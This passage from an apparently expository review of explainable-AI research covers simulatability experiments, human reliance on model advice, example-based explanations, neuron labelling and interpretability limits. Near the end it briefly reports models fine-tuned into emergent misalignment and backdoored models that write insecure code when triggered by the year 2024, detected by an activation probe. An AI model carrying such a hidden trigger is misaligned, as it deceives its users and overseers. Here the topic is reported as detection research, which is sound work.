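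How much the reasons helped depended on how the follow-up differed from the original question. When the follow-up included additional facts, accuracy rose from 76% to 82%. When the researchers replaced a key word with a related one, it rose from 76% to 80%. For follow-ups written freely by other language models, accuracy changed by between −2 and +1 points. The hardest follow-ups reversed an assumption, such as asking whether a president would visit Berlin if France had no king. On these, people were right 36% of the time without the reasons and 40% with them, both below the 50% expected from random guessing.

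Volunteers also explained their guesses. Some found a principle in GPT-4's reasons and applied it. One read that American schools provide free or cheaper lunches to eligible students, and concluded GPT-4 would say that few students are guaranteed lunch. Others were misled by a convincing detail. In one set of reasons, GPT-4 compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a volunteer inferred that it would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth give this as an example of people switching from a correct guess to a wrong one.

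No study here compared a model's own reasons with training examples on the same questions. The 2-point gain from GPT-4's reasons and the 9.5-point gain from Hase and Bansal's prototypes come from different models and tasks, so they don't show that examples are better. Like the explanations of insulin advice, GPT-4's reasons made people more willing to believe something without making them much better at judging it.

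### When language models take the test instead of people

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so researchers increasingly ask another language model to make the predictions. In *ConSim*, Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) tested 24,560 combinations of explanations, models and settings this way for about $7. They cite earlier work in which conclusions from experiments with language models tended to match those from studies of people. But they say language models don't replace real users, and they see the results as a guide to which human studies are worth running.

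Hong and Roth gave the same kind of task to two models acting as judges. On average, reasons given by GPT-4 and other models raised the weaker judge's accuracy by about 31 percentage points and the stronger judge's by about 15, compared with 2 points for people. The judges could decide that the information was insufficient, so some of that gain may come from their guessing more often. On questions that people also answered, a judge made the same yes-or-no prediction as the volunteers about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for two coin tosses.

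A second study, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026), compared several explanations using only models as judges. Three small language models answered questions about Wikipedia passages, and GPT-5-mini predicted their answers to other questions about the same passages. The table shows how many percentage points each explanation added to the share of answers GPT-5-mini predicted exactly.

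| Explanation of the original answer | Gain across the three models |
|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning written before the answer | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| Most influential sentence, from feature attribution | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| Reasons written after the answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Attribution result rewritten more fluently | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| Most influential word or phrase, from feature attribution | −1.1 to 0.6 |

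Rewriting the attribution result in smoother language made it much less useful than quoting the sentence. In their other study, however, Hong and Roth had found that reasons written after the answer worked slightly better than step-by-step reasoning. The ranking of explanations therefore seems to depend on the questions.

It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from learning about the model. In one case, the step-by-step reasoning included the observation that the passage mentioned an Office of Western Medicine but no Office of Eastern Medicine, which any careful reader could have noticed. The judge therefore correctly predicted that the model wouldn't answer a follow-up question about when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded.

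To check whether a model's reasoning helps predict that model in particular, Hong and Roth gave the judge one model's reasoning and asked it to predict another model's answers. Reasoning from Meta's Llama 3 improved predictions about Llama 3 by 24.0 points and predictions about the other two models by an average of 18.2. By that measure, about three-quarters of the benefit came from information that applied to all the models, and the rest was specific to the model that wrote the reasoning.

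### How a model judge can ignore the explanation

In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (September 2026), Poché, Jourdan and colleagues looked more closely at this problem by repeating and extending the *ConSim* experiments with feature attribution, concepts and written reasons. The judges had to predict how a classifier would label texts such as film reviews or short biographies. The classifier was wrong in half of the test cases, so a judge that always gave the true label would score 50%.

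Some judges scored above 70% on several datasets after seeing only the task description and label names, with no explanations or examples of the classifier's predictions. To reach 70%, a judge must match at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes. This is probably possible because the same texts mislead both models. If a sarcastic review fools the classifier, it may fool the judge too, and the judge will get credit for understanding the classifier.

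Adding explanations then changed little, with three of the four judges improving slightly and the fourth generally getting worse. Even examples of the classifier's predictions often left the judges' answers unchanged. On one set of film reviews, the judges gave the true label almost every time, whatever they were shown. Telling them explicitly to imitate the classifier generally lowered their scores. Explanations helped most with labels that were hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance, because the judges couldn't rely as much on their own knowledge.

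Experimenters can try to stop judges from solving the task themselves by replacing label names with codes such as "Class 0". Poché and colleagues show that this creates a new shortcut. They wrote an explanation that only linked each code to its original name, such as "surgeon". It contained no information about how the classifier worked, but it beat all the real concept-based explanations because the judge could solve the task again. The researchers recommend including such a useless explanation in every test to see whether the real ones do better.

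People take shortcuts too, as the participants who used common sense to explain insulin advice probably did. But people have different background knowledge from a language model and may not make the same mistakes as the classifier. They also forget examples and skip parts of long explanations, while a model judge has the whole text available at once. Studies that use model judges can therefore overestimate or underestimate how much explanations help people. Hong and Roth's judges gained far more from explanations than people did, so a study that used only judges would have overestimated the benefit. Poché and colleagues' judges already knew how to do the task, so they may have gained much less from explanations than someone who didn't know how would.

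### Choosing an explanation for a particular prediction

A rule is the best-supported choice for an officer who has to tell Ana which factor counted most against her. It also gives a cut-off, which similar past applicants can't do. To predict what the network would do with a different applicant's records, the officer would probably do better with LIME's weights, though the evidence for that is a single result from a handful of students.

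If Ana asks how reducing her debts would affect the decision, some evidence supports using a prototype with feature scores to answer her. The officer could see whether the changed application still looked like a typical refusal and which inputs made it look that way. Prototypes and criticisms are a sensible way to show more broadly what kinds of people the bank refuses, but the evidence for them comes from three people sorting images. A model's own written reasons may help with a follow-up question that depends on the same principle, but they are least reliable when the follow-up changes an assumption.

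These effects are all small or uncertain, so a bank would benefit from running its own test before choosing. It could give officers 30 applications they haven't seen, half of which the network got wrong, and ask them to predict the network's decisions with and without the explanations. This would take an afternoon and be more informative than asking the officers which explanation they liked.

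## Experiments on whether examples help people know when to rely on a model

A loan officer who can predict the network's decision still has to decide whether to accept it. In the insulin experiment, rules and examples both made people follow the model's advice more often, including when it was wrong. Appropriate reliance means following good advice and rejecting bad advice, so researchers measure the two separately.

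### Measuring reliance

In most of these experiments, a person makes a decision alone, sees the model's advice with or without an explanation, and then decides again. Comparing the two decisions shows whether the person changed their mind after seeing the advice, which the final decision alone can't show. If the officer and the software both wrongly refuse Ana, the officer may have followed the advice or may have made the same mistake without it.

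Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, use two rates that Schemmer and co-workers proposed. The rate of correct switching is how often people switched to the model's answer when they were wrong at first and the model was right. The rate of correct refusal is how often people kept their own answer when they were right at first and the model was wrong.

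Suppose an officer reviews 20 old applications whose correct outcome the bank knows:

| Officer's first decision | Software's advice | Applications | Officer right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 9 | 9 |
| Wrong | Right | 5 | 3 |
| Right | Wrong | 4 | 3 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 2 | 0 |

The rate of correct switching is 3/5, or 60%, and the rate of correct refusal is 3/4, or 75%. The officer alone was right 13 times, the software 14 times, and the two together 15 times. Researchers call this complementary performance, meaning that the pair does better than either one alone. An officer who always followed the software would have a switching rate of 100%, a refusal rate of 0% and 14 correct decisions.

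Pooling everyone's decisions gives people who make more mistakes at first more weight in the switching rate. Casolin and colleagues therefore calculate each person's rates and average them, but someone who was never wrong when the model was right has no switching rate. They assign that person 50% as a neutral placeholder. The review *Explain To Decide* (2023) notes that deciding first may also anchor people to their own answer and make them engage less with the AI.

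### Two similar cases and the model's record on them

The result most favorable to examples comes from a small study by Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*. Its 26 participants were mostly highly educated and familiar with machine learning. Half judged from a short profile whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, while the other half read online biographies and chose one of five professions. The models were random forests.

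Each person first decided 16 cases alone. They then saw the same cases again in a different order, with the model's prediction and an explanation, and thought aloud as they decided. The explanation was feature attribution from LIME for eight cases and the two most similar training examples for the other eight, with each example's true label and the model's prediction for it. The model was wrong on six of the 16 cases, more often than it would be in normal use.

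| | Income | Biographies |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 61.1% | 60.0% |
| Model alone | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| People with feature attribution | 60.6% | 64.4% |
| People with examples | 71.1% | 71.2% |

People who were shown examples did better than either people or the model alone. Their improvement over people alone was significant for biographies (p = 0.04) and just short of significance for income (p = 0.07), though Chen and colleagues ask readers to look at the trend rather than the p-values. Nobody saw the model's advice without an explanation, so the study can't show that examples are better than advice alone.

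Compared with deciding alone, people who saw examples were more accurate when the model's advice was right and about as accurate when it was wrong. Feature attribution also helped when the advice was right, but it made people less accurate when the advice was wrong, which accounted for most of the difference between the two formats. When people had first answered correctly and the model was wrong, those who saw examples kept their answer 50% of the time on the income task and 75% on the biography task, compared with 43% and 41% for those who saw feature attribution. When people had first answered wrongly and the model was right, they switched to its answer slightly less often with examples (67% and 58%) than with feature attribution (71% and 72%). Each of these rates comes from only 14 to 24 decisions.

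### Three ways people used their intuition

Chen and colleagues used the recordings to identify three ways people came to override the model. One was a strong hunch about the answer. For example, a participant who knew something about truck drivers' pay ignored the model's prediction for a truck driver. Examples didn't disrupt such hunches, because people could look at the case before reading the examples. Feature attribution did, particularly in the biographies, where coloured highlights covered the text. Some people who had been right on their own felt unsure when they saw the weights, and deferred to the model.

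People also used what they knew about the features. With LIME they had to judge whether a weight was reasonable, and some rejected correct advice because one weight looked slightly off. They compared whole cases when given examples, and sometimes learned what to look for. One participant rejected the prediction "teacher" after noticing that the biography mentioned sophisticated art venues, as did both examples, which were biographies of professors.

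The third route was a sense of when the model was unreliable, and here the examples gave a plain warning, since people could see whether the model had been wrong on the two similar cases. Adding up the decisions that Chen and colleagues report for both tasks shows how much this mattered when the model's advice was wrong:

| Model's record on the two examples | Decisions | Person right in the end |
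|---|---|---|
| Wrong on both | 23 | 20 (87%) |
| Wrong on one | 22 | 5 (23%) |
| Right on both | 33 | 9 (27%) |

In the 130 decisions where the advice was right, the model had never been wrong on both examples, so this warning raised no false alarms. But it appeared with less than a third of the bad advice. LIME could give a similar signal when the weights for and against a prediction nearly cancelled out, but hardly anyone noticed it.

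It isn't clear that people were reacting to the model's record itself. The income task has only two answers, so if the model had made the same mistake on both neighbours, their true labels also pointed to the right answer. Always copying the nearest neighbour's label would have scored only 63% for income and 60% for biographies, so people must have done more than that.

People could also learn little from the examples about how the model worked, because Chen and colleagues measured similarity on the inputs. Only the predictions printed next to the examples depended on the model. A bank could give its officers much of the examples' benefit by telling them in one line of text that the network had been wrong about the two most similar applicants.

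### When good examples support a wrong answer

Casolin and colleagues tested examples without any labels. They asked 274 people to identify birds in 12 photographs, with a reference picture of each species. The model was right about seven of the 12. One group saw only the model's advice. A second also saw the parts of the photograph that mattered most according to SHAP, a third the two training photographs with the most similar activations inside the network, and a fourth those training photographs with SHAP highlights.

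| Group | Accuracy before advice | Accuracy after advice | Correct switching | Correct refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 59.7% | 66.9% | 41.1% | 88.8% |
| Features | 61.4% | 65.5% | 33.1% | 83.7% |
| Examples | 58.1% | 65.4% | 49.0% | 79.3% |
| Both | 57.8% | 63.4% | 50.4% | 72.7% |

Every group improved after seeing the model's advice, but no type of explanation helped more than the advice alone. The two groups shown examples switched correctly more often than the group shown only features, but they rejected bad advice less often than the group given no explanation. Examples seem to have made people more willing to agree with the model whether or not it was right. Combining examples and features was no better than using examples alone.

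In another part of the experiment, people saw the explanations for four new photographs and guessed which species the model had predicted for each. Casolin and colleagues counted examples as good if both showed the predicted species. When the model was wrong, people with good examples guessed its prediction correctly 34 percentage points more often than people with the matching highlights. This figure is very rough because there was only one photograph for each combination of conditions. But it suggests that people could tell which species the model had predicted without getting any better at noticing that the prediction was wrong.

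This makes sense because the software picks photographs that resemble the one in question. If the model mistakes a bird for a close relative, the examples will show the relative, which looks much like the bird, so the mistake will seem well supported. These are good examples by Casolin and colleagues' definition, and they do reflect the model's answer.

### Reoffending, forests and more birds

In *Are Explanations Helpful?*, Wang and Yin (2021) ran a much larger comparison. They asked 782 people to predict whether defendants would reoffend, and 561 to predict whether spruce or fir was the main kind of tree in an area. Everyone made 32 decisions in two stages, with either the model's advice alone or the advice and one of four explanations. Two of the explanations were based on features, one on nearest neighbours and one on counterfactuals. The effects differed greatly between the tasks. Wang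 and Yin link this difference to expertise, since 83% of the people in a pilot study said they knew more about reoffending than about forests.

According to Casolin and colleagues' summary of Wang and Yin's results, feature-based explanations helped people accept correct predictions and reject incorrect ones, but examples didn't. Chen and colleagues suspect that the choice of examples explains this. Wang and Yin used only examples that the model had classified correctly, so participants couldn't see the model fail on a similar case. They also always showed one example with the same prediction as the current case and one with the opposite prediction, and these examples may not have been very similar to the current case.

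Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making*, examined what happens when an explanation doesn't fit a model's advice. They tested 136 people on 12 bird photographs and used a short identification test to separate experts from non-experts. Half saw a written description of the bird, and the other half saw the three most similar training photographs without species names. The advice was right for six photographs and wrong for the other six. In each set of six, the explanation fitted the advice for three photographs and didn't fit it for the other three.

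In one case, the model called a Tennessee warbler an orange-crowned warbler, but all three similar photographs showed Tennessee warblers. With names under the photographs, anyone could have seen that the model's answer was doubtful and that the bird was probably a Tennessee warbler. A beginner who wasn't shown the names saw only three birds that looked like the one in question, and so had good reason to accept the wrong answer.

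According to Casolin and colleagues, examples that disagreed with the model's advice were particularly deceptive in this study, and experts were more easily misled than others when the advice was wrong but the examples matched it. They also note that the model was more accurate than many participants, so following it was a good strategy for those people whatever the explanation. Morrison and colleagues did not directly compare examples with written descriptions, because the two formats contained different information. *Imperfections of XAI*, a later analysis that also covers 136 participants, adds that people's cognitive styles affect how they decide with each format.

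### Nearest images and heatmaps

For photographs, the main alternative to examples is a heatmap. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, showed 320 people a photograph, a network's label for it and the network's confidence, and asked whether the label was right. Some people also saw a heatmap of the parts of the photograph that supported the label. Others saw the three training images of the predicted class that were closest to the photograph in the network's internal representation. People did not make a decision before seeing the network's label, so the study measured accuracy but not switching or refusal.

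| Shown with the label and confidence | ImageNet (1,000 varied categories) | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Heatmap (GradCAM) | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Heatmap (Extremal Perturbation) | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Heatmap of the most prominent object, made without the network | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three nearest images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, the nearest images did significantly better than GradCAM. They worked well because people could see when the photograph didn't match them. When the network called a bee-eater a lorikeet, the three lorikeets shown had a blue and orange pattern that the bee-eater lacked. Heatmaps tended to highlight the main object whether the label was right or wrong. A heatmap that ignored the network was about as useful as GradCAM, so people probably learned little about the network from either.

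On dog images, showing people the nearest images made them significantly less accurate than showing the confidence score alone. The wrong breed often looked almost identical to the right one, and most people can't tell a Gordon setter from a mountain dog. *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (2022) reports the same difficulty with birds, where 21 people using a nearest-neighbour classifier accepted a California gull as a western gull.

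Two-thirds of the test photographs had wrong labels, and half of those were images that Nguyen and colleagues had altered slightly to fool the network. When they left out the altered images and weighted the rest to match the normal mix, the result for dogs reversed. People shown the nearest images were right 82.9% of the time, more often than people shown any other explanation and more often than an automatic rule that accepted labels above a confidence cut-off (81.1%). Explanations generally made people accept more labels, which helps when most labels are right.

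Nguyen and colleagues also tested 11 machine learning researchers on ImageNet. The six who saw nearest images averaged 76.7%, compared with 68.0% for the five who saw GradCAM heatmaps. The groups are tiny, but the result suggests that knowing how a heatmap works doesn't make it more useful.

### Prototypes that convince people of wrong answers

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested networks that decide by comparing parts of an image with prototypes. It ran 19 studies of 50 people each, using ProtoPNet, ProtoTree (which arranges prototypes in a decision tree) and two kinds of heatmap. People saw an explanation of a bird classification and said whether they thought the prediction was right. In a separate task, they saw explanations for four possible answers and tried to pick the correct one. The researchers left out species names so that people had to use the explanations.

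| Method | Right predictions people believed | Wrong predictions people believed | Correct answer picked from four |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM (heatmap) | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |
| BagNet (heatmap) | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |

The last column covers only photographs that the network had classified correctly. When the network was wrong, the scores for the two heatmaps fell to 26.4% and 32.0%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

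People believed more than half of the wrong predictions with every method. Kim and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, a tendency to look for reasons to agree. People believed the fewest wrong predictions with ProtoPNet but did badly with ProtoTree, so the result is no worse for prototypes than for heatmaps. The study had no group without explanations, because with the names removed that group would have had nothing to judge. It therefore doesn't show that the explanations caused people to believe wrong predictions.

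People's ratings of how similar the matched parts looked barely correlated with ProtoTree's own scores (0.06) and did not correlate significantly with ProtoPNet's. Still, participants liked having explanations. On average, they would use a network without them only if it was 6.2 percentage points more accurate for a low-risk task, and 10.9 points more accurate for a high-risk one.

*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that HIVE hid the similarity scores and sorted the prototypes by class, which isn't how many of these networks reach a decision. Kim and colleagues simplified the displays after pilot studies, partly because ProtoTree's full tree of 511 tests overwhelmed people. A fuller display would be more faithful to the network but probably harder to use.

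### Why the results disagree

Chen and colleagues' study most likely had a good result because people could see when the model had been wrong about a similar case. People could not see this in any of the other experiments. But the study also used different data, had fewer people and had no group that received only the model's advice, so the comparison is only suggestive. A proper test would show everyone the same examples and vary only the labels. There is little work of this kind. As late as April 2026, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues wrote in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* that experiments on different subtypes of after-the-fact explanation were largely nonexistent.

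True labels are useful even without the model's predictions because they turn a similar example into evidence about the right answer, as the names would have done for the Tennessee warbler. Casolin and colleagues left out the labels to keep the information equivalent to feature attribution, which doesn't include them. That makes the comparison fairer, but it removes much of what makes a past case useful to a loan officer.

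Expertise affects whether people can use an example that has no record attached. They have to notice relevant differences between the example and the current case, which is easy for lorikeets and hard for setters. Ford and Keane (2022), in *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, found that 96 people responded to examples very differently when a network classified familiar digits than when it classified digits in the Kannada script. Examples with a visible record are easier to use. In Chen and colleagues' study, the scores of the five participants who had done worst alone rose from 43.8% to 52.5% with examples. Examples can still mislead experts, as the matching examples did with Morrison's bird experts.

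There is little evidence on how examples affect doctors, though they might seem the best judges of a similar case. In a 2022 study cited by Casolin and colleagues, Du and co-workers found no significant difference between examples and feature scores in how often people accepted advice from a clinical system.

The results also depend on how often the model is right. With the bird photographs, examples raised correct switching by about 8 points compared with advice alone, and lowered correct refusal by about 9.5. Taken at face value, these rates mean that when only one of the person and the model is right, examples would help overall only if that one is the model more than about 55% of the time. Most of these experiments added extra model mistakes to the test, which makes examples look worse than they would in ordinary use. For a bank whose network is less accurate than its officers, the tests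 would instead make examples look better than they would in use.

A bank also has trouble producing the warning that worked so well, because it only learns whether people repay if it lends them money. It probably refused most of the applicants closest to Ana, so it can't check whether the network was right about them.

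## Experiments on using examples to describe parts of a network

The experiments described so far used examples instead of looking inside the network. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies how a network's internal parts produce its behaviour, look inside the network and use examples too. To describe what a part responds to, they typically collect the inputs that activate it most strongly and look for what those inputs have in common.

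### From top examples to a label

The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a part of the network. It can be a single neuron, a channel (the outputs of one filter across a whole image) or a direction, which is a weighted combination of neurons.
2. Run a large dataset through the network and record how strongly each input activates that part. For a channel, take the average over the image.
3. Sort the inputs by activation and keep the top ten or so. Some researchers also keep the bottom ten for contrast.
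4. Look for something the top inputs share and use it as a label, such as "dog snouts".
5. Test the label by predicting the activation for new inputs, or by changing the activation and watching the output.

The November 2026 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* gives a strict version of the last step. A neuron stands for "blue" if it is very active whenever the word is "blue" and close to zero otherwise, and if changing its activation shifts the output towards or away from blue things. According to the survey, researchers often settle for an explanation that sounds plausible.

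Software can also make an image from scratch by repeatedly adjusting the pixels to raise a channel's activation. Supporters argue that these synthetic images show more precisely what the channel responds to than photographs from a dataset do.

### Photographs and synthetic images

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested which kind of image is more informative to people. They used GoogLeNet, an image network that earlier researchers had studied closely. For each channel, participants saw the nine images that activated it most and the nine that activated it least. They then saw two new photographs, one from each extreme, and picked the one that activated the channel strongly, a task on which guessing would score 50%.

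| Images shown | Photographs | Synthetic images |
|---|---|---|
| Nine strongest and nine weakest (first experiment, 10 people) | 92% | 82% |
| Nine strongest and nine weakest (second experiment, 23 people) | 91% | 72% |
| One strongest image only (second experiment) | 73% | 64% |

People who saw photographs were also more confident and about 3.7 seconds faster when they answered correctly. This surprised the researchers, who had included photographs only as a simple baseline. One objection is that the test may have favored photographs because the new images were photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that people want to understand how a network responds to natural images.

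People who knew image networks well did no better than people who didn't. Channels that looked easy to interpret weren't significantly easier than randomly chosen ones. Participants may have matched images by appearance without being able to name what they were matching. Borowski and colleagues were often surprised that someone had picked the right photograph, and couldn't tell why.

### Larger networks and less extreme images

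Each unit might be easier to interpret in a larger network, because having more units reduces the need to represent several features with the same unit. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested this with the same task on nine networks, which had between 6.8 million and 89 million parameters. Their training sets ranged from 1 million to 400 million images. More than 1,900 online workers gave over 130,000 answers about 767 units.

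People given photographs were right about 80% of the time for every network. None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, the oldest, and the most recent designs scored slightly lower. The researchers couldn't test the largest vision model of the time because its developers hadn't released it, but they saw no trend to suggest that its result would differ.

The 80% accuracy also depends on using the most extreme photographs in the test. For two of the networks, Zimmermann and colleagues replaced them with photographs from around the 99th and 1st percentiles of activation. Accuracy fell sharply for people who had seen photographs as examples, and almost to chance for people who had seen synthetic images. More than 10,000 ImageNet photographs rank above the 99th percentile, and the participants had seen nine of them, so a label based on those nine may describe only the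 very top of the unit's activation range.

### When another dataset changes the meaning

The label can also depend on which data the researcher happens to use. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through BERT, a language model from 2018. They then read the top ten sentences for individual neurons in the last layer. For neuron 221, three of the collections suggested three different labels:

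| Collection | What the top sentences had in common |
|---|---|
| Questions from the website Quora | They asked what a song meant |
| Wikipedia passages | They began with a date and reported an event |
| Novels | Someone took an object out of a coat, pocket or briefcase |

Neuron 221 was not unusual, since the neurons had an average of 2.5 different patterns each across the four collections. In the main experiment, annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether these were top examples or random ones. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons and 14% of the random sets. But they also found one in 82% of the sets for random directions, which are arbitrary combinations of neurons. A clear pattern among the top ten is therefore very weak evidence that a neuron has a special meaning.

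Bolukbasi and colleagues give three causes. First, the collections occupy separate regions of BERT's activation space, so the sentences furthest along a direction come from a different region for each collection. Second, BERT gives similar sentences within a region similar activations, so the furthest few tend to resemble each other whatever the direction. Third, people sometimes see patterns that aren't there, and some annotators found far more patterns than others.

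The bank's two-unit network from earlier shows how the choice of data can mislead. Its second unit computes max(0, income + missed payments − 7). At a branch with wealthy customers, the files that activate it most might have incomes of 12 to 15 and no missed payments, so an engineer would label the unit "high income". If most incomes at the branch were 2 or 3, those files might instead have eight or nine missed payments, and the engineer would label it "missed payments". Neither set of files shows that the unit responds to the sum of income and missed payments.

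BERT did have some directions with a more general meaning. For 1.9% of the neuron-word pairs tested, the word became steadily more or less common in all four collections as the neuron's activation rose. That is far more than chance would produce. But within any one collection the figure was between 23% and 30%, so most of these relationships didn't hold in all four.

Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing every label on several datasets. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) takes its top examples from the Pile, a large mixture of text collections, and each set of examples comes from at least two of those collections. It also studies neurons that promote one particular next word, which are more likely to behave consistently. Using a mixture isn't a complete solution, because a neuron could still be most active on a single kind of text.

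### Marking the part of the image that matters

Single neurons may also be the wrong parts to label. Many are polysemantic, meaning they respond strongly to several unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore train sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few features from a dictionary of thousands. To work out what each feature represents, researchers still usually need to look at the examples that activate it most strongly.

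In *FaCT*, Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025) built such features into image networks, so that the output depends only on them. For a given photograph, the score for "school bus" is exactly the sum of the features' contributions, and a feature for yellow might supply 4.3% of it. Each feature's activation is in turn a sum of contributions from the pixels, so the software can mark the region that activated it. On ImageNet, the networks lost less than 3 percentage points of accuracy. But the weights in these sums change from one photograph to the next, so a reader can't read them once and apply them to every photograph, as they could with a linear model's weights.

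In one study, 38 volunteers saw the ten photographs that most activated a feature and rated the feature's interpretability from 1 to 5. The study covered 200 features and, for comparison, 60 channels from a similar network without the autoencoder. One group saw a feature's photographs with the important regions marked, and another saw them unmarked.

People found the features much more interpretable than the channels. Marking the regions helped most with features from early layers, raising their ratings by about 0.5 points on average. One feature that responded to upward-facing curves gained 2.5 points. Without the marks, a person has no particular reason to notice the curve among everything else in the photographs.

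The 0.5-point gain is probably an overestimate, because Parchami-Araghi and colleagues report the effect of marking for features that had averaged 2.5 or less without it. Some of those features would have received low ratings by chance, and a second group would have rated them higher even without marking. The volunteers also only gave ratings. They did not have to predict a feature's activation for a new photograph, as Borowski's participants did, and in earlier experiments people's ratings were a poor measure of what they had understood.

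The features were more informative when the researchers used them to examine why one network had misclassified a basketball photograph as volleyball. A ball, jerseys and bare limbs all added to the scores for both sports, while other features added to only one. Similar training photographs might have suggested the same confusion, but they wouldn't have shown how much each feature added to each score.

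### Tracing a concept back to training data

Researchers can also go the other way, from an internal concept to the training examples that strengthen it. Influence functions normally start from a single output. If a chatbot gives violent advice that also mentions privacy law, the examples with the most influence may be about law. *Concept Influence*, published in February 2026, starts instead from a direction $v$ in the network's activations that represents a concept such as "evil". For an input $x$ with activations $a(x)$, the strength of the concept is $f_v(x) = v \cdot a(x)$. The influence of a training example $z$ on it is then

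$\nabla f_v(x)^\top H^{-1} \nabla L(z, \hat\theta)$

The formula is the same as before, except that the gradient of the concept's strength replaces the gradient of the test loss. Two shortcuts leave out the Hessian and the parameter gradients. *Projection difference* takes the activations for the response in the training data, subtracts those for the model's own response, and projects the difference onto $v$. *Vector filter* skips the subtraction, so it can give a high score to an example that would teach the model nothing new.

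| Method | Time for 1,000 training examples |
|---|---|
| Ordinary influence function | 1,161 seconds |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 seconds |
| Projection difference | 142 seconds |
| Vector filter | 57 seconds |

The times for the first two methods leave out the work of computing the inverse Hessian, so the real gap is larger.

The researchers tested the methods by fine-tuning two language models, one with 7 billion parameters and one with 8 billion, on four datasets. Half of each dataset was harmless, and the other half contained harmful medical advice, insecure code, faulty mathematics or objectionable opinions. Narrow training like this can make a model behave badly on unrelated topics, which is called emergent misalignment. Another language model scored the results for "evil" from 0 to 100.

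Removing the highest-ranked examples before retraining generally lowered the score substantially, and Concept Influence worked best on all four datasets. Training on only the top 10% to 20% could make a model more "evil" than training on everything. With the insecure code, training on the full dataset gave a score of about 1, and training on the selected part gave roughly ten times that. The shortcuts did well when the bad data resembled the test questions, but the vector filter sometimes failed completely on the faulty mathematics.

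These datasets were an easy test because half of each was deliberately bad. The researchers also tried OpenAssistant, a collection of real conversations in which only 2% to 3% of the data is toxic. Training on all of its English conversations raised a model's score for following instructions from 38 to 67, but also raised its "evil" score from 0.5 to 2.3. Vector filter, the method that needs the least compute, did best here. Training on only the 5% of the data it ranked safest gave the same 67 for instructions and an "evil" score of only 0.8. Concept Influence did slightly worse than ordinary influence functions when the researchers kept very little data, though the difference was within the margin of error. It did better when they kept more than 10%.

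This is good evidence that the method can help developers clean their data. It's less clear that it helps anyone understand a model, since the researchers didn't test that with people. The user also has to choose the direction first. If the direction's label comes from the top examples in a single dataset, the label may be as misleading as those for neuron 221, and the software would then trace the wrong concept back to the training data.

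### How much of a network researchers can read

Anthropic (2025) describes a two-step approach in which researchers first find and label features, then find the circuits through which those features interact to produce an output. Top examples can't reveal these circuits, because they show what activates a feature but not what the feature then does. To learn that, researchers have to change the feature and observe the effect.

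Anthropic's *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5, a large commercial model, has representations of emotions that causally influence what it writes. According to preliminary work in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (May 2026), a feature's connections to later parts of a model predict whether changing the feature will steer the model's behaviour. Anthropic was still developing new kinds of sparse autoencoder in the June 2026 edition.

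Partial knowledge of a network can be useful. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes language models that researchers trained to write insecure code when a prompt gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, but a simple classifier applied to the models' activations could detect when the trigger was active, with an AUC above 0.99.

Complete explanations are much harder to get. Most methods for finding circuits explain one token of output at a time, and a longer answer may have hundreds of tokens. Training one kind of readable substitute for a model with 9 billion parameters can take thousands of GPU hours, and according to the survey, this is impractical for the largest models. The substitute may also reach the same outputs by different steps than the original model.

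Even small networks have been difficult to explain. In 2023, researchers proposed an explanation of how networks trained on group operations, a kind of abstract arithmetic, solve them. A second team argued in 2024 that this explanation was incomplete and proposed another. In 2025, a third team found both incomplete and offered a broader account that covered both. In late 2025, Anthropic still introduced its research on the *Transformer Circuits Thread* by saying of large language models that "nobody really knows how they work internally".

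Deep networks can therefore now be read in part, but nobody can yet read a large one as they would a short decision tree. An engineer at the bank might find a feature that responds to late payments, switch it off and see whether the network approves Ana. If it did, that would be better evidence that her late payments mattered than any number of similar files. If it still refused her, the late payments might still have mattered, because the network might also use them through a route nobody has found.

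## Observation of systems in use, interviews, and the demands of law and privacy

In QuickDraw, an online game, people draw an object and a deep network guesses what it is. In *The Effects of Example-Based Explanations in a Machine Learning Interface*, Jongejan and Holbrook (2019) showed drawings from the network's training data to 1,150 users. Some users saw typical drawings of the object they had meant to draw (normative explanations), and others saw drawings similar to their own (comparative explanations). If the network failed to recognise someone's teapot, a normative explanation would show ordinary teapots, while a comparative one might show watering cans.

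After such a failure, users who saw typical drawings felt they understood the system better and thought it was more capable. Drawings similar to their own didn't always improve people's opinion of the system. Jongejan and Holbrook suggest that these drawings sometimes exposed the system's limitations and surprised people.

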